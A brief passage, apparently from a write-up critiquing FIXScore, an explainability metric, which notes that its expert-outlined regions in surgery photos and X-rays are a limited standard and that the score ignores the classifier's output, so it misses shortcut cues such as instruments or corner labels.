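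The expert regions also have limits as a standard. Surgeons outlined the organs in the surgery photographs, but for the X-rays Jin and colleagues used a segmentation network to outline 14 anatomical structures. More importantly, FIXScore does not use the output of the classifier being explained, so a set of units gets the same score whether the classifier relies on the organs, a surgical instrument or a label in the corner.
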